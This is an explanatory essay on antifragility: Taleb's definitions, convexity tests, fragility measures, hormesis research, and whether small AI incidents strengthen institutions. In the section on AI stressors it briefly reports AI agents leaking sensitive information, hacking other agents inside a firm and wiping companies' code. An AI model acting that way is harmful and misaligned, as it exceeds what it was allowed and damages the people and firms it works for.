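# Antifragility and whether societies can gain from AI-driven stressors

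## What antifragility means, and the claim about AI

Antifragility is the property of improving under shocks, volatility and errors. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a professor of risk engineering at New York University, coined the word, which has since spread to risk analysis, engineering, biology and computer science. Some researchers also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now regularly cause disruption, and it matters whether societies come out of it stronger, weaker or much the same.

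Taleb (2011) introduced the word "antifragility" in *Antifragility*, a short essay for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors for a scientific concept that would improve everybody's thinking. The essay starts with a parcel stamped "fragile" or "handle with care" because rough treatment would damage its contents. The true opposite would be a parcel stamped "please mishandle", because rough treatment would tend to improve its contents. Most people say the opposite of fragile is "robust", "solid" or "unbreakable", but a parcel like that would merely survive. Taleb found no simple word for the true opposite in any of the main language families, so he coined one for anything that benefits on average from variability.

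The book *Antifragile: Things That Gain from Disorder* followed in 2012 and made much broader claims. In the prologue, available on Penguin Random House's page for the book, Taleb credits antifragility with evolution, the rise of cities, technological innovation, corporate survival and bacterial resistance, among other things. He also argues that modern governments and experts have weakened the economy, health and education by suppressing volatility, much as a month in bed weakens the muscles.

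### Fragile, robust, resilient, antifragile

A thing is fragile if variation harms it, and if one large shock harms it far more than many small shocks that add up to the same total. A wine glass, for example, can survive a thousand light taps but shatters in a single fall from the table. *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (Taleb, 2012), a draft chapter of the book, makes this contrast in its title.

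*Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025), which urges AI safety researchers to adopt an antifragile perspective, compares a block of steel with a rubber band. The steel is robust because a fall changes it very little. The rubber band is resilient because it stretches and then returns to its old shape. A muscle is antifragile, at least under moderate loads, because lifting them leaves it able to lift more.

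Authors use "resilient" in different senses. Taleb wrote that "the resilient resists shocks and stays the same", which is close to what most engineers mean by robust. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* uses the term much more broadly. Its "AI resilience" covers whatever society sets up to foresee AI-driven disruption, withstand it, adapt to it and recover quickly. Its example is the protections, such as seat belts, that societies built around the car. A country that introduces seat belts after years of road deaths ends up with safer roads than before, so resilience in OpenAI's sense includes some of what Taleb would call antifragile.

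Resilience in the narrower sense, the ability to recover, is distinct from antifragility. A bank that restores its service two days after an outage has shown resilience, but it has gained from the outage only if the next one is less likely or less damaging than it would otherwise have been. Jin and Lee regard robustness, resilience and antifragility as complements. Robustness protects a system against known disturbances, resilience lets it recover from temporary shocks, and antifragility builds on both, because a system must survive a shock to improve after it.

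### To what, by what measure, over what range

A stressor is an event or pressure that disturbs a system, whether the system gains or loses from it. Heavy lifting, a market crash, a burglary and a new competitor are all stressors. Calling a system "antifragile" does not establish whether it gains from a particular stressor unless one also specifies what it gains from.

*Book Review* (2013), one reader's selection of some eighty paragraphs from Taleb's book, reprints his example of a boxer who may improve from fight to fight and still break down in tears when his girlfriend leaves him. An old widow may have the opposite qualities. Taleb remembers a physically frail one who scolded militiamen during the Lebanese civil war for shattering her window, while they pointed their guns at her. Because the boxer gains from punches but suffers from rejection, neither "fragile" nor "antifragile" describes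 him as a whole.

Whether a system appears to gain from a stressor depends as much on what is measured as on the stressor itself. A boxer may become more skilled over his career while his brain deteriorates, and someone who counted only his wins would conclude that the punches were good for him.

Protection from volatility also depends on the size of the shock. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells Taleb's parable of two brothers. John works for a large bank and receives $3,000 every month. George drives a cab and averages the same, but his income rises when a convention comes to town and falls in a downturn. John's job protects him only against small shocks, though he believes it protects him from volatility in general. A large enough shock would bankrupt the bank and leave him with nothing, a risk he could not detect from years of steady pay.

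Taleb stated these limits himself. The 2011 essay describes fragility "over a certain range of variations" and says that organisms benefit from stressors only "up to a point". It also notes that an investment portfolio may respond differently to a small fall in the market than to an extreme one. In the book, only "a certain class of errors" helps, namely those that do not destroy the system.

A claim of antifragility should also state who gains. In an interview, Slate's *"Antifragile" Is the New Buzzword You'll Be Hearing* (2012), Taleb pointed to restaurants. Each one is fragile, but the trade as a whole benefits by working out why a particular restaurant failed. The bankrupt owner doesn't share that benefit. A complete claim would therefore be something like "the restaurant trade gains, in the quality of what it offers, from the failure of individual restaurants, so long as not too many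 fail at once."

### Stressors that come from AI

An AI-driven stressor is one that AI systems or their use cause. An AI incident is something narrower, a particular event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. The main kinds of stressor are these:

- AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on their own, sometimes misbehave: Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, cites news reports of agents that leaked sensitive information, hacked other agents inside a firm and wiped companies' code.
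- People misuse AI to do deliberate harm, and in November 2026, as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, relate, Google reported the first attackers whose AI found weaknesses and launched cyberattacks with no human involved.
- AI tools find flaws in existing software faster than people can investigate and repair them.
- Synthetic media, such as fake but convincing video or audio of a real person, make fraud and extortion easier.
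- Job loss follows where AI takes over paid work, and Jackson warns that displacement on a large enough scale could provoke a violent backlash.

These events are hard to count. Using figures from the AI Incident Database, TIME reports a steady rise in incidents such as deepfake-enabled scams. The public database draws on news coverage, and Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, attributes part of the rise to closer press attention.

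The kinds of stressor also differ in ways that affect whether anyone can learn from them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates intentional harm (harm by design, misuse, attacks on AI systems) from unintentional harm (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from integrating AI into an organisation's work). Unlike the cause of an accident, an attacker responds to the repairs that follow, and may learn as much from a failed attack as the defender does. Job loss differs from both because the pressure can last for years, often with no single event to investigate.

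The flood of software flaws shows what a full claim of gain would look like. Writing after a run of failures in American air travel, banking and office software, VandeHei and Allen report that government officials and AI experts expect the disruption to last for months. AI did not cause all of it. The government blamed a nationwide grounding of flights on a botched replacement of old copper wires. But banking executives and National Security Agency officials reportedly told lawmakers that rushed repairs of AI-discovered flaws had contributed to some of the outages. The hopeful reading is that each repair closes a flaw to attackers permanently, so software ends the period safer than it began. Here the stressor is the discovery of flaws, the measure is the number that attackers can still exploit, and the speed of careful repair sets the range. If discoveries outpace careful repair, engineers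 either leave flaws open or hurry and break things, and the gain may well disappear.

### Two claims about AI incidents

The descriptive claim is that institutions come out of small AI incidents stronger. In Jackson's more cautious version, adopting a new technology takes experiments, some of which fail, so a run of minor incidents could be a sign that the necessary learning is under way. He adds that how much harm this learning will involve is an important unknown.

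OpenAI has built a policy, iterative deployment, on a related idea. *Our principles* commits the company to "deploying systems iteratively, and learning from their interactions with the world". The company traces this practice to GPT-2, an early language model that it hesitated to release in full. It now considers that worry misplaced and ranks iterative deployment among the most important things it has worked out. The episode is weak evidence for the descriptive claim, because OpenAI itself says the harm it feared was not a real danger, and the lesson was about excessive caution. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) points out that the same document asks for several changes in society so that the world can adapt, which leaves some of the work of adapting to people outside the company.

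The descriptive claim is factual, and evidence for it would show that institutions that went through a small incident did better afterwards, on a stated measure, than similar institutions that had no incident. Improvement over time is not enough, because an institution may improve for unrelated reasons. Institutions also don't learn from incidents automatically. The AI Incident Database exists because its founder saw companies repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of failures, whereas aviation had long archived and analysed its accidents.

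The prescriptive claim is that society should therefore accept small AI incidents rather than do everything possible to prevent them, or even welcome them as beneficial. Taleb's complaint about overprotection lends support to the milder form, because if removing stressors weakens a system, a regulator who prevented every small failure might do harm. The stronger form appears as a hope for warning shots, meaning AI incidents alarming enough that they might change policy before a worse one occurs. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay from the effective altruism community, rejects that hope as callous and argues that people will experience a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what such an event would mean.

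Even if the descriptive claim were always true, the prescriptive one would not follow from it. Taleb's discussion of the *Titanic* shows why. Following Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering, he argues that if the ship had not sunk, shipbuilders would have kept building larger liners until a worse disaster happened, so the deaths saved more lives than were lost. Nobody can check this, because the worse disaster never happened. But even if he is right, accepting the sinking in advance would have been a mistake, because the owners could have fitted lifeboats for everyone aboard.

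Moving from the descriptive claim to advice requires several further premises, any of which can be false even if the claim is true. The gain has to exceed the loss, and Jackson warns that losses from incidents could become too great for a firm or even a country to bear. There must also be no less harmful way to learn the same thing. If a simulation can reveal a fault, for example, there is no reason to wait for it to cause a failure in a hospital. Jin and Lee want AI systems to grow stronger through exposure to rare events, but they call for recoverable failures in simulations or small trials and reject "reckless disorder".

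Small incidents also have to stay small. Jackson compares them to fires, some of which begin as an untended campfire in a dry forest. A policy that tolerates small incidents may also raise the chance of ruin, a loss the system cannot recover from, and no amount of earlier learning makes up for such a loss. The lessons from small incidents also have to apply to the larger danger. A bank that has dealt with a hundred deepfake frauds has learned more about fraud, but perhaps nothing about handling an AI agent that disrupts the power grid.

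The last premise is about who bears the harm. Jackson expects late adopters of AI to learn from the mistakes of early adopters, who suffer the consequences. Firms that chose to take the risk may have little to complain about, but a customer who loses their savings in a scam made no such choice. Taleb's prologue contains a rule against this: "Thou shalt not have antifragility at the expense of the fragility of others." That rule is in tension with his remark that the passengers of the *Titanic* "were sacrificed for the greater good".

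One can also accept the prescriptive claim without the descriptive one. Someone who believes that nobody learns from small AI incidents might still accept them because they think AI's benefits outweigh the harm, a judgement that doesn't assume antifragility.

Writers have used Taleb's word "antifragility" for at least four mechanisms, and whether institutions gain from AI incidents depends on which one is supposed to produce the gain. In a convex response, the average result rises when a stressor varies more around the same mean. In hormesis, an organism benefits from a low dose of something that harms it at a high dose. Selection improves a population because its weaker members fail and others replace them. Learning from failure requires people to find out what went wrong and change what they do. Critics dispute whether one word should cover all four.

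## The mathematical definition of antifragility

Taleb's formal definition of antifragility is based on convex response. On a graph of benefit against stressor size, with harm counted as negative benefit, the response is a straight line if every extra unit of the stressor changes the benefit by the same amount. Variation in the dose then makes no difference to the average benefit, because the effects of doses above and below the average cancel out.

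A response is concave if its graph bends downwards, so that an increase in the stressor does more harm than an equal decrease does good. Taleb uses road traffic as an example. Extra cars hardly slow traffic on an empty motorway, but on a crowded one, by his rough figures, 10% more cars can lengthen a journey by 50%. Suppose a trip takes 38 minutes with 90,000 cars, 40 minutes with 100,000 and 60 minutes with 110,000. Two trips with 100,000 cars take an average of 40 minutes, but one trip with 90,000 and one with 110,000 take an average of 49, even though the average number of cars is the same.

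A response is convex if its graph curves upwards, so that an increase in the input adds more to the outcome than an equal decrease takes away. In Taleb's example, a weightlifter builds more strength by lifting 100 pounds once than by splitting the same total evenly into two lifts of 50 pounds, at least until the weight nears the lifter's maximum.

### The test for a gain from variation

To test for convexity, choose a level x of the stressor and a deviation d. Then compare the average benefit at x + d and x − d with the benefit at x itself:

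D = [f(x + d) + f(x − d)]/2 − f(x)

Here f measures benefit, so a positive D always means a gain from variation and a negative D means a loss. Some other authors reverse the meaning of the signs. In *Working With Convex Responses*, Taleb and West (2023) use the same formula to compare giving a cancer patient two equal doses of a drug with giving 120% of the dose followed by 80%. Their f is tumour size, so a negative result favours the uneven schedule.

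In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) apply the test to an imaginary government that expects 9% unemployment and a budget deficit of 200 billion. At 8% unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. D is therefore (−75 − 550)/2 + 200, or −112.5. If 8% and 10% unemployment are equally likely, a forecast based on average unemployment understates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion.

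Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906, extends the test from two equally likely values to any distribution. If f is convex over the whole range of a varying quantity X, then

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

where E stands for the average. In words, the average of the benefits is at least as large as the benefit of the average. The proof is short. Draw the straight line that touches the curve at the mean of X. A convex curve never dips below that line, so the average benefit is at least the average height of the line. Deviations above and below the mean cancel out along a straight line, so its average height is its height at the mean, which is f(E[X]). For a concave curve the inequality runs the other way.

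When d is small, D is approximately (d²/2)f″(x), where f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends. (Taleb and West print this approximation with a minus sign, which contradicts their own formula.) Doubling the deviation therefore roughly quadruples the gain or loss. The approximation does not include the slope of the curve, which determines whether more of the stressor helps or harms.

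### Small incidents are cheaper but still cost something

Suppose the harm from an incident is the square of its size, so that f(x) = −x². Ten incidents of size 1 do 10 units of harm in total, while one incident of size 10 does 100. This function is fragile because D equals −d² at every level of x, which means that variation always increases the average harm.

Small incidents still harm such a system, though each does less damage than a large one, and a year without incidents would bring no loss. Ten small incidents reduce the total loss if they replace the large one, but if the large one happens anyway, the total is 110. If they merely make the large one less likely, perhaps because people repair whatever failed, they reduce the expected loss only when they cut its probability by more than 10 percentage points. The shape of the curve is not evidence that they cut it by that much.

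Sometimes small shocks automatically replace a large one. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's hidden positions and hurriedly sold about $70 billion of stocks, losing about $6 billion. Taleb argues that ten smaller banks, each selling a tenth as much at different times, would have lost almost nothing. Splitting the sale into ten leaves no large sale to make. AI incidents are different, because a chatbot's minor error today does not automatically reduce the size of a disaster next year.

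### A gain from variation when every dose harms

Suppose the benefit is minus the square root of the dose, f(x) = −√x. A dose of 1 does 1 unit of harm and a dose of 2 does about 1.41, because each equal increase in the dose adds less harm than the last. Doses of 0 and 2 average about 0.71 units of harm, while two doses of 1 average 1 unit. D is about +0.29, so the response is convex and gains from variation. The best dose is still zero, because any larger dose does harm.

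The D test compares an uneven supply of a stressor with an even supply of the same total, not with the absence of the stressor. A city with this response curve should prefer a few very bad days to many slightly bad ones, but it has no reason to seek out either.

Taleb and West overlook this difference. They call a response locally antifragile if it is convex over some range. They also list fifteen forms of disorder, including variability, error, time and stressors, and claim that a system that gains from one gains from all of them. The square-root curve is a counterexample, since a system with this response gains from variability in the dose but loses from a larger dose. Because of cases like this, critics say "antifragility" is used in more than one sense.

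Convexity can even be a sign of damage. Taleb and West point out that harm levels off once something is totally broken. Further blows do little to a shattered cup, for example, so the curve falls steeply and then flattens, which makes it convex.

Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026) argue in *Beyond Resilience*, a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, that convexity alone does not make a system antifragile. The system must have both a "Jensen gain", which is D extended to a distribution of stressors, and a "post-disruption gain". To find the post-disruption gain, engineers expose the system to a stressor, adapt it, apply a comparable stressor and check whether it performs better than the original would have. In an invented example, performance starts as 1 − 0.3ε², where the stressor ε is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and the Jensen gain is −0.025. After the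 adaptation, performance becomes 1 + 0.2ε² and the Jensen gain is +0.017. The post-disruption gain is 0.5ε², which is positive for every stressor except zero.

Post-disruption gain is much closer to what people mean when they say an institution came out of a crisis stronger. But neither measure subtracts the damage from the first disruption, so a system could score well on both and still be worse off overall.

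A convexity statistic can be positive even when a system performs worse under stress. In *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez gave banking-risk questions to five arrangements of AI agents, first in clean form and then with contradictory, excessive, ambiguous or outdated information added. Answer quality fell by 32% to 35%, but all five arrangements had a positive "Jensen gap" because the researchers calculated it from the spread of the stress, which they reconstructed from the answers, rather than from answer quality. They regard a positive gap as a sign that a system might later learn from the stress, and don't claim that any of the five improved.

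### How Taleb and Douady define fragility

D is about the average result, but fragility is mostly about the worst results, so Taleb and Douady define it by the left tail, the part of the distribution that contains the extreme losses. They choose a centre, Ω, and a threshold below it, K, at which the thing breaks. For example, a firm might be equally likely to gain or lose $8 million each year, and go bankrupt if it lost more than $10 million. Ω is then $0 and K is −$10 million.

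The dispersion on the losing side, s, is the average distance below Ω, with any result above Ω counted as zero. The firm is 8 below Ω half the time, so s is 4. The left-tail shortfall, ξ, is the same average, except that only results below K count. The firm never loses as much as 10, so ξ is 0. Taleb and Douady prefer this shortfall to the probability of falling below K because the probability doesn't measure how bad the consequences are.

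Fragility at K is the rate at which the shortfall rises as the dispersion rises, or ∂ξ/∂s. Suppose the firm's yearly gains and losses grow to $12 million, still averaging zero. The dispersion rises from 4 to 6 and the shortfall from 0 to 6, so the fragility over that interval is 6/2, or 3. Nobody could have seen this in the accounts from the calmer years, when losses never came near the threshold. If an insurer had covered every loss beyond $9 million, the shortfall would have stayed at zero and the firm would have been robust to the change. Taleb and Douady give the similar example of an insured house, assuming the insurer is safe.

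Their main theorem links this definition to the shape of the response. Let X be an outside source of stress, where low values are bad, and let φ(X) be the outcome, where φ is an increasing function. The outcome is more fragile than X, at matching thresholds, exactly when a weighted integral of φ's second derivative below Ω is negative. Roughly, the response has to be concave in the tail. If K is far enough out, the weights are positive in the tail and negative near the centre, so concavity adds fragility near the breaking point but reduces it near normal conditions. For a normal distribution, K is far enough out at about 1.6 standard deviations below the centre.

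The theorem is useful because one can look for concavity without knowing how likely a disaster is. Taleb and Douady suggest a simple check. A bank that has tested itself against a 15% fall in the stock market can repeat the calculation at 10% and 20%. If its position worsens more at 20% than it improves at 10%, compared with the 15% result, its risk is growing in the tail. They mention Dexia, which got into financial distress a few days after passing a stress test. The check shows which way the bank's response curves but not the chance of failure, and a bank whose losses rise at a steady rate between 10% and 20% may still collapse at 50%.

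### Why antifragility is not the mirror image of fragility

Taleb and Douady call an outcome antifragile if it benefits from dispersion on its good side and its left tail is robust, meaning that its fragility stays below a fixed limit. The requirement on the left tail makes this more than the definition of fragility with gains in place of losses. They sort outcomes by their tails, which are fat if extreme results carry a lot of weight and thin if they carry little.

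| Extreme losses | Extreme gains | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fat tail | Fat tail | Fragile |
| Fat tail | Thin tail | Fragile |
| Thin tail | Thin tail | Robust |
| Thin tail | Fat tail | Antifragile |

An outcome with two fat tails can benefit greatly from some shocks and still count as fragile because, as Taleb and West put it, "to do well one must first survive". Suppose a trading firm earns nothing in a steady market, gains 150 in a boom and loses 100, its entire capital, in a crash. D is (150 − 100)/2, or +25, so the firm passes the D test. But a crash would put it out of business, so it could not collect the gains from later booms.

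Sometimes a system has a limited left tail only because someone else takes the loss. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models why capitalism has survived so many crises. It represents the economy as a collection of limited-liability firms, each counted at its value or at zero, whichever is higher. The total is then convex, and Ova concludes that the economy gains from volatility that destroys individual firms.

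A single firm shows where that gain comes from. Suppose the firm is worth 10 and a shock is equally likely to add or subtract 20. The owners end up with 30 or nothing, an average of 15, so for them D is +5. In the bad case, the firm is 10 short of what it owes, and its creditors bear that loss. Their average loss of 5 equals the owners' gain, so D for owners and creditors together is zero. Any gain to the economy as a whole must come from something outside this formula, such as other firms making better use of the failed firm's staff and equipment.

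Taleb and West call antifragility local because it holds only over a particular range. Many responses follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat at low doses, then steep, then flat again as the effect approaches its maximum. They plot one for a drug whose effect runs from 0 to 100 and reaches 50 at a dose of 10. The curve is convex below a dose of about 9.8 and concave above it. Alternating between doses of 6 and 10 gives an average effect of about 25, compared with 10 for a steady dose of 8. Alternating between 10 and 14 gives about 73, compared with 86 for a steady 12.

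Cities have such limits too. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) points out that no physical system of finite capacity can be convex for shocks of every size, because a large enough shock exhausts any buffer.

Taleb and West also define antifragility with respect to one variable at a time, so a system may respond convexly to one stressor and be fragile to another. Taleb's example is a boxer who gains from punches but not from rejection.

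### What the test would need for AI incidents

To apply this mathematics to a society, one would need a measure of the stressor, a separate measure of the outcome, and the curve that relates them. Taleb and West write that the analysis cannot apply if nobody can express the outcome as a number.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These counts don't measure the size of each stressor, which the formula requires, because a fake video and a fatal crash each add one.

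The counts also depend on definitions and reporting. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm, whereas the OECD's monitor lists events that could plausibly lead to harm separately as hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms, such as a child's growing dependence on an AI system, rarely produce a single event to report, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) concludes that databases probably undercount them.

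Severity ratings do not supply the missing sizes, because they can only be treated as a ranking. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats MIT's ratings of 1,498 incidents this way. On their scale of 1 to 5, a 4 is worse than a 3 by some unknown amount. The sign of D depends on these amounts, which nobody has measured. For example, one pair of incidents might be rated 2 and 4, and another pair both rated 3. If ratings of 2, 3 and 4 stand for 10, 100 and 1,000 injuries, the mixed pair averages 505 injuries, far worse than the other pair's 100. If they stand for 10, 100 and 110, the mixed pair averages 60, which is better than 100.

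The ratings also describe harm, which is an outcome, so a response curve that used them to measure the stressor would plot harm against itself. Researchers would have to measure the stressor separately, for instance by counting how many people a faulty system served before its owner switched it off.

Data on outcomes are even less complete. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the risks companies disclose in their US securities filings, but it has no data on what the incidents cost. If a filing doesn't mention the relevant risk, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have left the cost out. A narrower measure, such as the number of software flaws that attackers can still exploit, is more realistic, but an improvement on it would not show that society as a whole had gained.

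Nobody has measured the curve relating the size of AI-driven shocks to a society's gains or losses. Two annual counts are too few to show its shape, and the large shocks that matter most for the left tail have the fewest observations. Ghoroghi describes the same difficulty with cities, whose uneventful years provide too little information to estimate convexity. He proposes pooling data from several cities, systematically recording near misses as aviation does, and simulating large shocks.

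Antifragility is easier to measure on a test rig than in a society. Flowerday and colleagues analysed data from a series of staged attacks on an industrial control system. The sensor readings strayed less from normal as the series went on, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the order of the attacks and the size of the deviation. They don't claim that the system had improved, because to show that, they would have to document a change to the system and then repeat a comparable attack. Nobody can rerun an AI incident on a society as it was before it adapted, so researchers would have to estimate the response curve by comparing institutions that faced incidents of different sizes.

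## Hormesis and strengthening by small doses

Toxicologists routinely plot dose-response curves by giving groups of organisms different doses of a substance and comparing each group with one that received none. Some of these experiments show hormesis, in which a low dose benefits the organism and a high dose harms it. People who hope that small AI incidents will strengthen institutions often have something like this in mind, but nobody has yet plotted such a curve for a society.

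### From Schulz's yeast to Calabrese's reviews

*Hormesis in Aging and Neurodegeneration* dates the discovery of hormesis to 1888 and credits it to the German pharmacologist Hugo Schulz, who was testing disinfectants on yeast. Low concentrations sped up the yeast's metabolism, while higher ones slowed it and eventually killed the yeast. Schulz turned the finding into a law for every substance. As *Novel Perspective of Hormesis in Evolution* states it, small doses stimulate, moderate doses inhibit and large doses kill.

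Schulz then announced that he had found the principle behind homeopathy, treatment with extremely diluted substances. In *Hormesis: Path and Progression to Significance*, Calabrese (2018) blames that claim for decades of hostility from mainstream medicine, although other laboratories repeated the yeast results. According to *Hormesis and Female Sex Hormones*, the word "hormesis" first appeared in 1943, when Southam and Ehrlich reported that an extract of red cedar slowed the growth of wood-decaying fungi at high concentrations and stimulated it at low ones.

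Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, has since become the idea's main advocate. Using a database of published experiments, he describes a typical curve in which the benefit rises from zero to a peak as the dose increases, falls back to zero at a threshold, and turns into harm beyond it. The peak response is usually only 30% to 60% above that of the unexposed group, and the best dose is often a tenth to a twentieth of the threshold dose. The width of the beneficial range varies much more. *Hormesis: induction by Aloe vera extracts and individual constituents* reports that the range is often more than 50-fold and, in a few per cent of examples, more than 1,000-fold, so the safe range for one substance is a poor guide to that for another.

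Effects this small are hard to tell from chance. Calabrese reports that the peak was about 20% in experiments with one dose below the threshold and about 60% in those with six or seven, and he concludes that experiments with few doses miss the true peak. He may be right, but the largest of seven noisy readings also tends to be higher than a single reading, even when the substance does nothing. He accepts that if the unexposed group varies a lot, researchers may mistake background variation for hormesis.

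### Damage, repair and overcompensation

In the best-known mechanism, a small dose does some damage, and the organism overshoots in repairing it, which leaves it with more protection than before. While that extra protection lasts, a larger dose does less harm. Biologists call this preconditioning. Calabrese notes that some low doses stimulate an organism directly, without damaging it first.

The genetic harm from radiation depends heavily on whether cells can repair the damage. Early geneticists studied mature fruit fly sperm and concluded that genetic damage was permanent and accumulated with every exposure. William Russell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory later studied more than two million mice, examining reproductive cells at other stages of development, and found that the damage depended on how fast the radiation arrived. Female mice exposed to about 27,000 times the background level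 had no more mutations than unexposed mice. Their egg cells could prevent or repair the damage, but mature sperm cannot repair it.

Russell's mice were resilient but gained nothing, since they ended up no better off than the unexposed animals. A later experiment by Azzam and colleagues, which Calabrese also describes, did find a gain. Very low doses of radiation increased DNA repair so much that the exposed cells had less mutational damage than unexposed cells.

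A dose that strengthens through damage and repair has to meet four conditions:

- The organism must have a repair mechanism that the dose sets off.
- The dose must stay below the threshold at which damage outruns repair.
- The organism must have time to recover before the next dose.
- The later threat must be similar enough to the earlier one for the same defences to work against it.

Two threats can meet the last condition even if they look quite different, as long as the same defences work against both. Taleb and West quote a finding that *E. coli* bacteria short of glucose or nitrogen become more resistant to hydrogen peroxide. The bacteria's response to starvation also helps protect them against the chemical.

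### How common hormesis is, and whether regulators should use it

Calabrese and the consultant Paul Mushak disagree about how often hormesis occurs. Calabrese's team searched 20,285 articles and found 668 dose-response relationships that met its entry criteria. Mushak (2010), in *Hormesis: A Brief Reply to an Advocate*, counts 245 of these (37%) as hormetic by the team's own standards, but only 74 (11%) by the usual test of statistical significance. Calabrese (2009), in *Hormesis: A Conversation with a Critic*, had already argued that statistical errors invalidated an earlier version of this critique. Mushak replied that the right denominator depends on the question, and that his question was how many of the 668 candidates were hormetic.

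Even by the more generous count, most of the candidates did not show hormesis. *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health* (Cook and Calabrese, 2006) claims that hormesis is more common than the curves regulators now assume. That claim is compatible with the count, because a pattern can be more common than its rivals and still be absent from most experiments.

The dispute over regulation is sharper because it affects how much of a toxic substance people may legally be exposed to. US regulators have generally assumed that any dose of a cancer-causing substance, however small, adds risk in proportion to its size. Cook and Calabrese wanted them to take hormesis into account, and acknowledged that the risk values for cancer would then be about 100 to 200 times higher than those in use. In *Hormesis: A New Religion?*, Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2006) accused them of inconsistency for defining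 hormesis as low-dose stimulation, whether or not it does any good, while arguing for looser limits on the ground that low doses improve health.

Low-dose stimulation is often harmful. Calabrese himself lists cases in which low doses of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical, enlarged the prostate in some animals. He also lists cases in which low doses of anti-tumour drugs stimulated tumour cells, which helps the tumour but harms the patient.

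A substance can also help with one disease and cause several others. *Hormesis in Aging and Neurodegeneration* calls the apparent protective effect of smoking against Parkinson's disease one of the few consistent results in epidemiology, but that effect would be a poor basis for tobacco policy. *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships* argues more generally that hormesis on a single measure is unlikely to be useful for a poison that damages several organs in different ways.

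Calabrese has since proposed a compromise dose, at which the hormetic model predicts the greatest benefit and the proportional model predicts about one extra cancer per 10,000 people. He argues that if the proportional model is right, the extra cancers would be too few for even the most powerful studies to detect. But in a population of 100 million exposed to that dose, there would be about 10,000 extra cancers, and nobody could identify the people harmed by the error.

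### Why hormesis is not convexity

A hormetic response may gain nothing from variation. Suppose the benefit from a dose x is

f(x) = 2x − x²

In this example of hormesis, a dose of zero has no benefit, a dose of 1 has the greatest benefit, which is 1, and any dose above 2 does net harm. If doses alternate between 0.5 and 1.5 instead of staying at 1, each yields a benefit of 0.75, so the average benefit falls from 1 to 0.75 and the D test gives −0.25. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so varying the dose around any level lowers the average benefit, even at low doses that do good.

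A response can also be convex without hormesis. The square-root curve discussed earlier, f(x) = −√x, gains from variation even though every dose does harm. If antifragility means a convex response, then antifragility and hormesis can each exist without the other, contrary to the financial economist Eric Falkenstein's argument that antifragility reduces to hormesis.

Some hormetic curves do have a range in which variation helps, for instance when a very small dose is too weak to set off much repair. Take

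f(x) = 3x² − x³

The benefit is 0.625 at a dose of 0.5, 2 at a dose of 1, and 4 at the best dose, which is 2. It falls back to zero at 3 and is negative beyond that. Uneven doses help when the average dose is 0.5, since alternating between 0 and 1 gives an average benefit of 1, compared with 0.625 for a steady 0.5. They reduce the benefit around the best dose, where alternating between 1 and 3 also gives an average of 1, compared with 4 for a steady 2. Someone who can get only an average dose of 0.5 therefore benefits more from alternating between 0 and 1, but would benefit far more from a steady 2.

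The effect of ventilator pressure may depend on how it is spread over time. Taleb and West summarise studies in which continuous high pressure increased deaths, while occasional spikes helped to reopen collapsed air sacs in the lungs. They suggest that hormesis may reflect a "fitness dose", an amount and spread of stress to which the body is adapted, so that both too little and too much would be harmful.

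Neither formula includes time, so each calculates the benefit of a dose without accounting for earlier doses. Yet two identical doses a month apart may strengthen an organism that the same doses an hour apart would injure. A favourable D therefore doesn't show that the recovery condition is met.

### Adversity and growth in people

Seery, Holman and Silver (2010), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, looked for a hormetic curve in the effects of adversity. They asked 2,398 American adults which of 37 kinds of bad event they had ever been through, such as bereavement, assault, divorce or a natural disaster, and surveyed their mental health repeatedly over the next two years. Overall, more adversity was associated with worse outcomes. But people who had been through a few events reported less distress, less impairment, fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more satisfaction with life than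 people who had been through none. They also seemed to suffer less from new misfortunes. Outcomes tended to be best among people with two to four events.

The typical respondent, with seven events, was already past that point. More than two-thirds had five or more, so for most of these people another misfortune went with worse mental health. The comparison at the low end rests on only 194 people who reported no adversity. They were less conscientious and less emotionally stable than the group with two to four events, though the pattern held after controlling for personality. The survey also could not include people whom adversity had killed. Seery and colleagues stress that a correlation cannot establish that adversity caused the strength, and that they do not endorse deliberately exposing anyone to trauma.

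Later results conflict. *Lifetime adversity in the context of monthly adversity* (2022), a study of people in midlife, found that past adversity made the effect of new adversity worse. Bossert, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2024), in *Further exploring the impact of cumulative lifetime adversity on life satisfaction*, surveyed 1,009 adults and found that the effect depended on the type of adversity and how researchers measured it. Seery and colleagues had expected such variation. They cite evidence that people who have lived through a flood or an earthquake cope better with the next one, and that a second divorce lowers life satisfaction less than the first, but that repeated unemployment lowers it further each time.

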